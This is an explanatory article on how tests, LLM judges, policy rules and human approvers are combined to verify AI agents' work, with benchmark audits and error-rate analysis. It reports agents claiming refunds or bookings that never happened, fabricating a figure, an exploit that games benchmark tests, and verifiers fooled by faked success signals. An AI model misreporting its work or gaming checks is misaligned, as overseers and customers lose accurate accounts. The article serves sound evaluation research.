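# Combining specialised verifiers to make AI agents reliable

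## What a verifier is and how agents use several

A verifier accepts, rejects or scores what an AI agent has produced. It can be a test, a rule written in code, a language model acting as judge, a proof checker or a person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as query databases, edit files, run programs and write to customers. It often takes dozens of steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. The organisers of *Who Verifies the Agents?*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, regard verification as the main obstacle to reliable agents because developers lack a systematic way to tell whether a change has made an agent better.

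One verifier seldom covers everything a task requires. For example, in τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, a customer wants to return a tablet and asks for the refund on a credit card. The shop's policy permits a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and this customer paid with a gift card. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect, reproduces a run in which the agent offered the credit card anyway and the customer said yes. The retail policy of the original τ-bench, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), also requires the agent to list the details of a return and get an explicit "yes" before changing the database. Afterwards the agent should tell the customer truthfully what it did, and meeting any two of these three requirements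 does not guarantee the third.

### Terms and verdicts

The generator is the model or agent that does the work. A candidate is one attempt, such as an answer, a code patch, or a completed conversation and the resulting refund. The trajectory is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and observation. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the trajectory from the final state, which is the environment as the attempt leaves it. Verifiers differ in how much of this evidence they receive. In *Veritas*, a verifier for τ²-bench gets the messages and the database before and after the attempt. A verifier for SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, gets only the patched code, so it cannot establish how the agent arrived at the patch.

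A specification is a precise statement of the conditions a correct output must satisfy. People rarely have a complete one. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes every verifier as a proxy for human intent, because people often cannot spell out what they want until a counterexample reveals what they left out.

When a verifier answers yes or no, four verdicts are possible:

| | The candidate is correct | The candidate is wrong |
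|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts | True positive: a proper refund goes through | False positive: a refund to the wrong card goes through |
| The verifier rejects | False negative: the check blocks a proper refund | True negative: the check blocks the wrong refund |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts:

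TPR = P(accept | correct)  and  FPR = P(accept | wrong)

Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has an FPR of zero but is useless. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines both rates for a specific generator, verifier and set of problems. In its experiments, models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or from a model of the same family. A developer who measures a verifier's rates on one generator therefore cannot assume they will hold for another.

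### Kinds of verifier

An executable check is a program that computes the verdict. It may run unit tests on a patch, or compare the final database with the one the task should produce. A policy rule is an executable check on an action the agent proposes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible. Their main fault is brittleness, since they can reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern.

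An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess a candidate, often against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. A reward model is a similar model that developers train to output a score. Both can assess qualities that nobody can write a program to check, such as whether an explanation was clear. But *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls them weak verifiers because their scores are noisy and often poorly calibrated, and they accept many wrong answers.

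A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. Somebody must first write the claim in formal language, and the checker's verdict is very dependable as long as that formal statement expresses the claim that matters. A proof could establish that a shop's payment software never refunds more than the customer paid, but not that the customer understood a question they were asked.

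A person can weigh considerations that nobody wrote down. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the standard for calibrating model judges, though people are slow and expensive. Saad-Falcon and colleagues add that human verdicts are noisy.

Any of these can serve as an outcome verifier, which examines the final result, or as a process verifier, which examines the steps that led to it. The two can disagree in either direction. An agent may end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, or it may reach the correct result improperly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs by three models that τ-bench had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation of procedure, such as a false statement about the shop's policy. The exact shares deserve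 some caution because the auditor was a language model, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under audit, although the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand.

### Four checks on one refund

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the database comparison for tasks of this sort. Each simulated customer's instructions are written so that only one final database is right, and a program compares the agent's database with it. For the tablet, the comparison would establish that the agent returned the correct item, that the money went to a permitted place and that no other record changed. It would not show whether the agent asked for confirmation. As Yao and colleagues note, an agent that issues a return without asking first breaks the policy and can still earn the full score. *τ-bench* also searches the agent's messages for required figures, which covers a small part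 of the report to the customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, adds a yes-or-no rubric question in 30 cases where the database alone cannot settle a requirement. The comparison also needs the right final database in advance, which is available for test tasks but not for live customers.

A policy rule can check an action without an answer key. In the run from *LedgerAgent*, a gate compared the proposed refund with the payment record, blocked it before anything reached the database, and returned the reason to the model, which could then correct the destination. Such a rule covers only conditions that somebody has written in terms of data a program can read. It can check that the customer sent a message before the refund, but deciding whether that message agrees to this particular refund requires interpreting it. Here, the customer said "yes" to a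 refund to a credit card, and that consent does not cover the corrected refund to a gift card.

A judge can read the conversation for that. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, the judge's instructions require the agent to pause for confirmation before a consequential change, and a summary afterwards does not count. A judge can also assess whether the final report was clear, but it is harder to assess whether the report was true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench and found that in 47% of the failed retail runs the agent announced an action that had not taken place. Five judge models were poor at telling such runs from real successes. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and confident closing language raised the judges' scores whatever the agent had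 done. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the database to decide every requirement for which both the database and the conversation provide evidence.

A human approver sees the refund before it happens and may notice something odd about the case if the screen shows it. The evidence on approvers comes mostly from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of user reports, found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% caught it. Anthropic published the figure in support of an automated replacement for human approvers, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even an attentive approver who signs off the refund has no control over what the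 agent tells the customer next.

Because each check misses different errors, developers use several on the same task. A refund example in Anthropic's guide uses a judge for empathy and clarity, a database check that the refund went through, and a check on tool calls that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to $100 or less. The developer can require every check to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. Cao and colleagues favour the first option for mandatory duties, because a weighted sum lets a good outcome make up for a missing confirmation.

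### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

Developers use verifiers' verdicts to steer an agent while it works, to filter finished candidates, and to train the generator. The same verifier, for example one with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, does different damage in each use.

In steering, the verifier's objection goes back to the generator, which revises its work and submits it again. A false positive ends this loop with the mistake still in place, and the risk of one grows with every round. If a verifier accepts wrong work 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong revisions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that real loops can be worse, because the generator adapts to earlier verdicts and may find the verifier's weak spots. A false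 negative sends correct work back for repair, and *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models how the repair can then damage it. Both errors can leave the agent worse off than with no feedback. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested six models on questions about medical images, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of feedback from an unreliable verifier. Steering also depends on whether the objection helps the generator, which false positive and false negative rates do not measure. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of programs that draw diagrams, reports that a verifier can score work well but give poor guidance for revising it.

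In filtering, the generator produces several independent candidates and the system submits one that the verifier accepts. What counts is precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If p is the share of correct candidates before filtering, then

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

When half of the candidates are correct, the example verifier has a precision of 90%. When only one in ten is correct, its precision drops to 50%, so it is much less useful on hard tasks. A single false rejection only means the agent has to try again, whereas a false acceptance sends a wrong result to the customer. An agent can write ten patches and discard nine, but it cannot issue ten real refunds, so filtering actions like these requires a simulated copy of the database or a stage at which nothing is final.

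In training, verdicts become rewards. The generator attempts many tasks, and the training algorithm makes accepted behaviour more likely in future, so false positives reinforce mistakes and false negatives discourage correct work. Random errors do fairly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives that errors that depend only on whether the candidate is correct multiply the training signal by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 for the example verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, in single training runs. Errors with a pattern can do more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier that accepted wrong numbers only on one side of the true answer gave worse training results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though its false positive rate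 was lower at the start. The one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. By the same logic, a judge that rewards confident closings would teach a refund agent to write them.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

The case for verifiers is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. If this also holds for agents' work, even a modest verifier can improve a strong generator.

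Experiments with language models give it partial support. Lu and colleagues found that mathematical and logical tasks gained the most from verification. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then checked their own steps. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that marked every step as correct would already have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps.

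Open-ended work gives a specific reason to doubt that verifying is easier than solving. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject all others. The refund agent may look up the order before or after the customer's profile, and may word its request for confirmation in any way. Whoever writes the verifier has to foresee these variations and separate what the task requires from what it leaves open. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for agent tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only between 21% and 70% of valid ones. For coding agents, the Qwen Team argue that verifying is already becoming harder than solving.

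How easily a verifier can check an answer depends largely on what the generator must supply with it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a given number is such a product can be very hard unless its maker also supplies the primes. A verifier used as a filter can therefore require work in a form that it can check and reject everything else. It can reject some valid solutions, as long as it accepts enough of them that the generator eventually produces one. This approach does not work for some requirements, because no short piece of evidence can settle whether they are met. For example, an agent can attach a database record to prove that it issued a refund, but no similar record can prove that its explanation included everything the customer needed to know.

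## Checks that run as programs, and agents that write them

Someone has to decide which results an executable check should count as correct, and audits of widely used checks show that even experts often get this wrong. Agents now write checks too, and their most common mistake is to reject correct work.

### How a program reaches a verdict

For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, short programs that call one part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, takes its tests from the code change in which the project's developers fixed each bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark uses these tests to grade an agent. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests. Once it submits a patch, a program runs two sets of tests, and the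 patch must pass all of them. The first set failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the reported problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch broke anything else.

A tool-call check parses each call into a function name and arguments, then compares these with an answer key or a set of rules. It may require certain functions and forbid others, and it can test whether each argument has the right type and value. It must also follow the tools' conventions, such as default values. Yin and colleagues describe a DNA-analysis task in which the type of mutation defaults to "insertion", so a call that leaves it out requests the same operation as a call that states it. A verifier that the model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote for this task treated the missing argument as empty and so rejected valid calls.

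A state comparison checks what the agent changed. This is better evidence than the agent's own account, because a record changes only if a tool call takes effect. In one banking task from τ²-bench, the agent must verify a customer's identity and log the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted the logging call and its result. The conversation still contained the agent's request for identity details and the customer's date of birth. One verifier, which a coding agent had written without special guidance, accepted the altered run because it counted the conversation as proof of verification. Another verifier, which required a new log entry, rejected the run, as did the benchmark's official check.

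The comparison is uninformative, however, when the agent should change nothing. In 24 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. It receives full marks on 23 of those tasks.

### Defects in hand-written checks

Developers write the tests in a code change to check that particular change, so the tests can reject correct solutions that work differently. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test from the machine-learning library scikit-learn required a warning with exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of unfair tests, vague task descriptions or other faults. It thought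 the screening was probably too strict, since one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped trusting that benchmark too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name absent from the bug report, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered behaviour outside the task. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but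 the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests, so the figure of 59.4% does not extend to all 500 tasks. The faulty tasks it found amount to about 16% of the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, depending partly on how strictly reviewers judge. Another reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

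In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass, which was the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks.

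Zhang and colleagues found checks that were too lenient more often than checks that were too strict. They deliberately built wrong solutions and ran them through the official checks of several benchmarks. In DeepSWE, whose checks they considered the strongest they examined, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed. In a survival-analysis task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the check searched the script for five text patterns and accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers. These results are compatible with OpenAI's February audit, which examined tasks that models fail. Such an audit will mostly find tests that are too strict, while running deliberately wrong work through a check can only reveal leniency.

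A check can also fail if the agent can modify the environment where it runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no task but scored 100% on three coding benchmarks because their official tests ran in such an environment. An agent trained on such a check could learn the exploit, which would be reward hacking. Even if the tests are sound, a project's maintainers might not merge a patch that passes them.

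Yin and colleagues audited 267 tasks from existing benchmarks before building their own. They ran each official check on candidates with known labels, repeated the runs, and altered one condition of the check at a time to confirm that at least one candidate exposed the change. They excluded 45 tasks because of confirmed faults. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another five were tool-call tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules on default arguments. The other three came from SWE-bench, where the faults included giving full credit for an empty test report. One bug caused 35 of the 45 exclusions, so the overall exclusion rate of 17% is a poor guide to how often checks are faulty elsewhere.

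### Agents as authors of checks

Many agent tasks come without any check, and hiring experts to write one for each would be slow and expensive. VerifierBench tests whether agents can write these checks. A model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and has up to 90 minutes to write a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any candidate solution. It can test its drafts on solutions it invents, but it sees neither the official check nor the cases Yin and colleagues use to score it. All 19 models in the main comparison used the same harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it in a loop.

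The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden cases. Of these cases, 1,566 are valid. They consist of one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants, which change the presentation or reach the result in another way. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished work, near misses and patches that break something else, as well as 798 attacks that try to deceive the check, for instance by faking a signal of success. The main score is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy:

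score = TPR + TNR − 100

Here TNR, the true negative rate, is the percentage of invalid cases the verifier rejects. Both rates are averages over tasks. A verifier that always accepts, always rejects or guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. If the verifier reaches a verdict on every case, the score equals TPR − FPR, the same quantity that determines how much of the training signal remains after random errors.

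Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. GPT-6-astra came first, accepting 67.4% of valid cases and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 54.0 and Kimi K3 with 53.4. Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Valid cases accepted, average of 19 models | Invalid cases rejected, average of 19 models | Best score |
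|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

No model's verifiers accepted even half of the valid cases on state tasks. Comparing two databases is simple when a benchmark supplies the right one, but here the agent had to work out the right final state itself. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, carried out the required exchange in its test environment, recorded the resulting state, and wrote a verifier that accepted all nine valid cases. In the common harness, the same model relied on an exchange it had never managed to execute, and its verifier accepted none of the nine.

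Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's overall score to 66.2, the highest of any configuration. OpenAI's harness, Codex, lowered the four GPT models' scores by 4.1 to 26.6 points. The harnesses differed in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so these comparisons do not show what caused the changes.

Resistance to attack can also mislead a developer who looks at no other figure. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid cases.

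### Verifiers that reject everything

Generated verifiers accept 67% of valid solutions on average, but their errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Yin and colleagues examined nine models' verdicts case by case and found that 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that returned FAIL on every case of their task. In a separate batch with GPT-6-astra under four settings, 123 to 135 of the 222 verifiers accepted every valid case, 69 to 76 accepted none, and only 16 to 23 accepted some.

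If a verifier rejects every correct solution, more attempts do not help when it is used as a filter, and correct work earns no reward when it is used in training. Running the verifier on a single solution known to be correct would expose almost all of these failures, but the agents had no such solution and had to rely on tests they wrote themselves.

To see why those tests missed the problem, Yin and colleagues read the code and work logs of 16 faulty verifiers that GPT-6-astra had written. Each contained a condition that the task did not justify. In half of them, the agent's tests used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. One verifier for a bug in the web framework Django rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the correct repair belonged in such a file. The agent had tested the verifier on an invented fix to a different file, and that test passed.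 More tests with fixes to that other file would not have revealed the mistake. Tests with bad patches would not have revealed it either, because rejecting a bad patch is correct even when the verifier does so because of the unjustified condition.

In the other eight, the agent never saw its verifier accept a complete solution, said so in its final message, and delivered the verifier anyway. One of these verifiers judged a banking task, and its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query for a customer's past disputes. All nine valid cases used that query, so the verifier rejected all nine. This one mistaken condition made the whole program useless because a candidate had to satisfy every condition to pass.

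More reasoning effort did not help. When it was raised from low to high, GPT-6-astra's score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. At high effort, the agent often used up its 20 test executions per task, sometimes before it had written the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some executions for the finished verifier, tracing each condition it checks back to the task's instructions, and testing it with solutions that vary whatever the task leaves open. They did not measure whether this works. They chose the 16 verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split between the two causes does not show how common each one is.

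### Three aids for writing verifiers

Veritas, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to prevent such mistakes through the harness. Three of the researchers also worked on VerifierBench. Veritas gives a coding agent three additional kinds of material, each meant to address one cause of failure.

The first is an evidence header, which lists what the verifier will receive when it runs. A coding agent explores a live environment and tends to assume that the verifier will have access to the same things, but the verifier may receive only the final files. The header requires the agent to base every check on listed evidence and to give the database precedence over the conversation. If no listed evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked and may not invent a test.

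The second is a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airline operations and banking, which supplies obligations that a task leaves unstated. The agent searches the library as a set of files and uses only the rules that apply, since adding all of them would produce many irrelevant checks. In one airline task, a customer asks to use all of her free baggage allowance. Claude Code on its own wrote a verifier that required zero bags and rejected a correct booking. With the three aids, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership status, and its new verifier accepted the customer's one free bag.

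The third is a set of nine authoring principles. They require the agent to judge outcomes rather than implementation details, make each comparison as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong, reject work that only looks finished, and always deliver a file that loads. For example, in a task from the benchmark TB-Science, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The task includes a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. A verifier written by an ordinary coding agent checked only that the answer lay somewhere on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three points it selected, required an answer within 3 cm of each, and rejected the placeholder.

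Zhang and colleagues measured how well the resulting verifiers agreed with the official ones, using Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can flatter a verifier, because two verifiers that reject most candidates will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the generated verifier passes a share v of the candidates and the official one passes a share w, chance agreement is vw + (1 − v)(1 − w). Suppose each passes 40% of the candidates and they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is then 0.52, and κ is (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. The figures below count a missing verdict as wrong, so a harness that fails to deliver a working verifier loses points. GLM-5.2 wrote all the verifiers.

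| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.164 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 | −0.043 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 | −0.201 |

Veritas led on all four benchmarks, but by modest margins, and most configurations ran only once. Two runs of ordinary Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead there. The two terminal benchmarks are the fairer test, since Zhang and colleagues used tasks from the other two while designing the system. The advantage also depended on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks, but with GPT-5.6-sol it lost to Codex on all three benchmarks with a reported comparison.

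Removing the aids one at a time on τ²-bench gives the clearest evidence of what each contributes. Without the evidence header, κ fell from 0.787 to 0.726, and without the rule library it fell to 0.472. Without the authoring principles, it fell to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that the underlying harness achieved with no aids. Given more information but no guidance on how strict to be, the agent writing the verifiers added more conditions and rejected more correct work. Even the full system was still too strict on Terminal-Bench, where its verifiers rejected 97% of runs in which the agent did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

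All of these scores assume that the official verdicts are correct. To support that assumption, Zhang and colleagues discarded tasks and candidates on which they found the official check to be wrong. This left 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks they examined, and they scored 58 of those. Their screening could still have missed defects. If an official check is too lenient, a generated verifier loses points for correctly rejecting bad work. Most of the candidates were also artificial, such as a reference solution with one step removed, and real agents' attempts may be harder to judge.

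### Searching for a small set of checks

An agent that writes a verifier before any candidates exist has to guess which conditions will matter. When a developer already has outputs labelled right or wrong, a program can search for conditions that fit the labels. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses such labels to find a small set of Python functions that together predict whether an output is correct. Each function tests one property, and in most of the sets it finds, an output passes only if every function returns true.

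A language model first proposes several sets. The search then scores every set it has found so far:

score = F1 + α · exploration − β · (number of functions) + γ · feasibility

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, measured on the labelled outputs. The exploration term is √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)), where T is the total number of visits the search has made so far and t is the number of visits to this set, so it favours sets that the search has visited less often. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise, so a set that rejects everything gets 0. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ.

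At each step the search picks the set with the highest score. A language model examines a sample of that set's false acceptances and false rejections and diagnoses the errors. In a separate call, the model writes up to three revised sets, which may add, remove or change functions, and the program scores them. After 20 steps the search returns the set with the best F1, preferring a smaller one when scores are close.

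The final sets contained between one and six functions. The largest gain came on ComplexFuncBench, a test of multi-step tool use, where the F1 of GPT-5.4's set rose from 30.1 to 85.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best set for that benchmark, which includes a function that rejects runs ending with a message to the user straight after a tool has returned an error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from the search. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave the best sets to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to check a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench. On the AIME mathematics competition, it rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or four more problems out of 60.

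The F1 gains are probably overstated, because the researchers searched, chose the weights and measured the result on the same labelled outputs from GPT-4.1. Many of the finished sets still worked on another model's answers to the same problems, but GPT-5.4's set for ComplexFuncBench fell to 49.7, no better than its first attempt.

The checks also depend on a language model. According to the published prompts, the model reads each problem and output and fills in the fields that the Python functions examine. The best set of checks for AIME compares the final answer with a field called `reference_answer`. If the model has to supply that answer itself, the hardest part of the check is still the model's own attempt to solve the problem.

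## Model judges for work that no program can check

When no program can check whether an attempt succeeded, a developer can use a language model to judge it. Much of the evidence on such judges comes from computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop software by clicking and typing. Their trajectories consist largely of screenshots, and their tasks are often open to interpretation. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest opaque phone case must decide what counts as opaque.

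### From a trajectory to a verdict

The simplest judge is a model given a single prompt containing the task, a record of the trajectory and instructions for reaching a verdict. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a label, which a short program converts into a score. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used the labels "success", "partial success" and "failure", and scored the first as 1 and the other two as 0.

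*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier judges for web tasks that receive different parts of the trajectory. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the actions. WebJudge receives the full list of actions and the few screenshots that a model selects as most relevant, but not the final answer, since the agent may have made it up.

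A rubric breaks the verdict into separate decisions, which a program then combines. Each decision needs less evidence, and the developer can see which requirement failed. But a long checklist gives the judge more chances to make a mistake that changes the overall verdict. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 overall verdicts. Hand-written programs that checked the same items agreed with people on 97.3% of them and on 113 of the 120 overall verdicts. The programs could inspect the application's state directly, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence.

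As with other sets of checks, the developer can require every item to pass or set a threshold. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a run must meet every item to pass, with about 18 items per run. The judge agreed with people on 90.5% of the items. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a run that meets more than 80% of its conditions. A run with six conditions can therefore miss one and still pass, but a run with five must meet them all.

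Judges err in different directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that assessed whole trajectories was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. Another judge that assessed the same runs step by step was too lenient on 188. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge matched psychologists' scores on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When it differed, it most often gave the full 2 points where they gave 1, for a criterion the agent had only partly met.

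Some judges are far more accurate. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators rescored 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as full successes and five as partial successes. Of the 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 as full successes.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, receives the task, the screenshots, the full list of actions and the agent's final answer. It returns a score for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted, and a diagnosis of what went wrong.

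First, a model writes the rubric from the task alone. In early versions, the same call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to invent criteria that the agent's behaviour already met. Models also added requirements that nobody had asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The improved rubric did not include these requirements, and the agent passed with 5 of 6.

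Two further rules keep the rubric from penalising the agent unfairly. The first stops the verifier from deducting points repeatedly for a single mistake. For example, one agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for that choice but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. The second rule makes some criteria conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if such a flight exists.

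The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and later with the screenshots. To choose the screenshots, a model rates each one's relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few rated highest for each criterion. A model given every screenshot at once can miss the decisive one, and the last few screenshots may not include it. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten screenshots for closer analysis and made 65 model calls.

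If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence, and a difference between the two scores may mean that the agent fabricated something. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects that could not be anticipated when the rubric was written. For example, one agent only had to compare delivery times for a car part but also put the part in the shopping cart.

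The process score covers only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned / points available

The outcome verdict is a separate judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login wall stops an agent that has done everything right, the agent can earn the full process score, but the outcome is a failure. To reduce random variation, the verifier can repeat its last steps several times, then take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

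### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on 140 runs that in-house annotators had labelled. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, its agreement with the outcome labels rose from a κ near zero to about 0.7. They attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubrics. They also gave the code, without its prompts, to an AI research agent, which reached about 0.55 in roughly a day. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, whereas the human expert drew general rules from them, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it scored higher than the expert had. But the same prompts could produce a κ from 0.64 to 0.71, so small improvements may have been due to chance.

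A second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, is a better test because the researchers had not tuned the verifier on it. The table gives agreement on outcomes:

| Judge and model | κ, 140 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate | κ, 106 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
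| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

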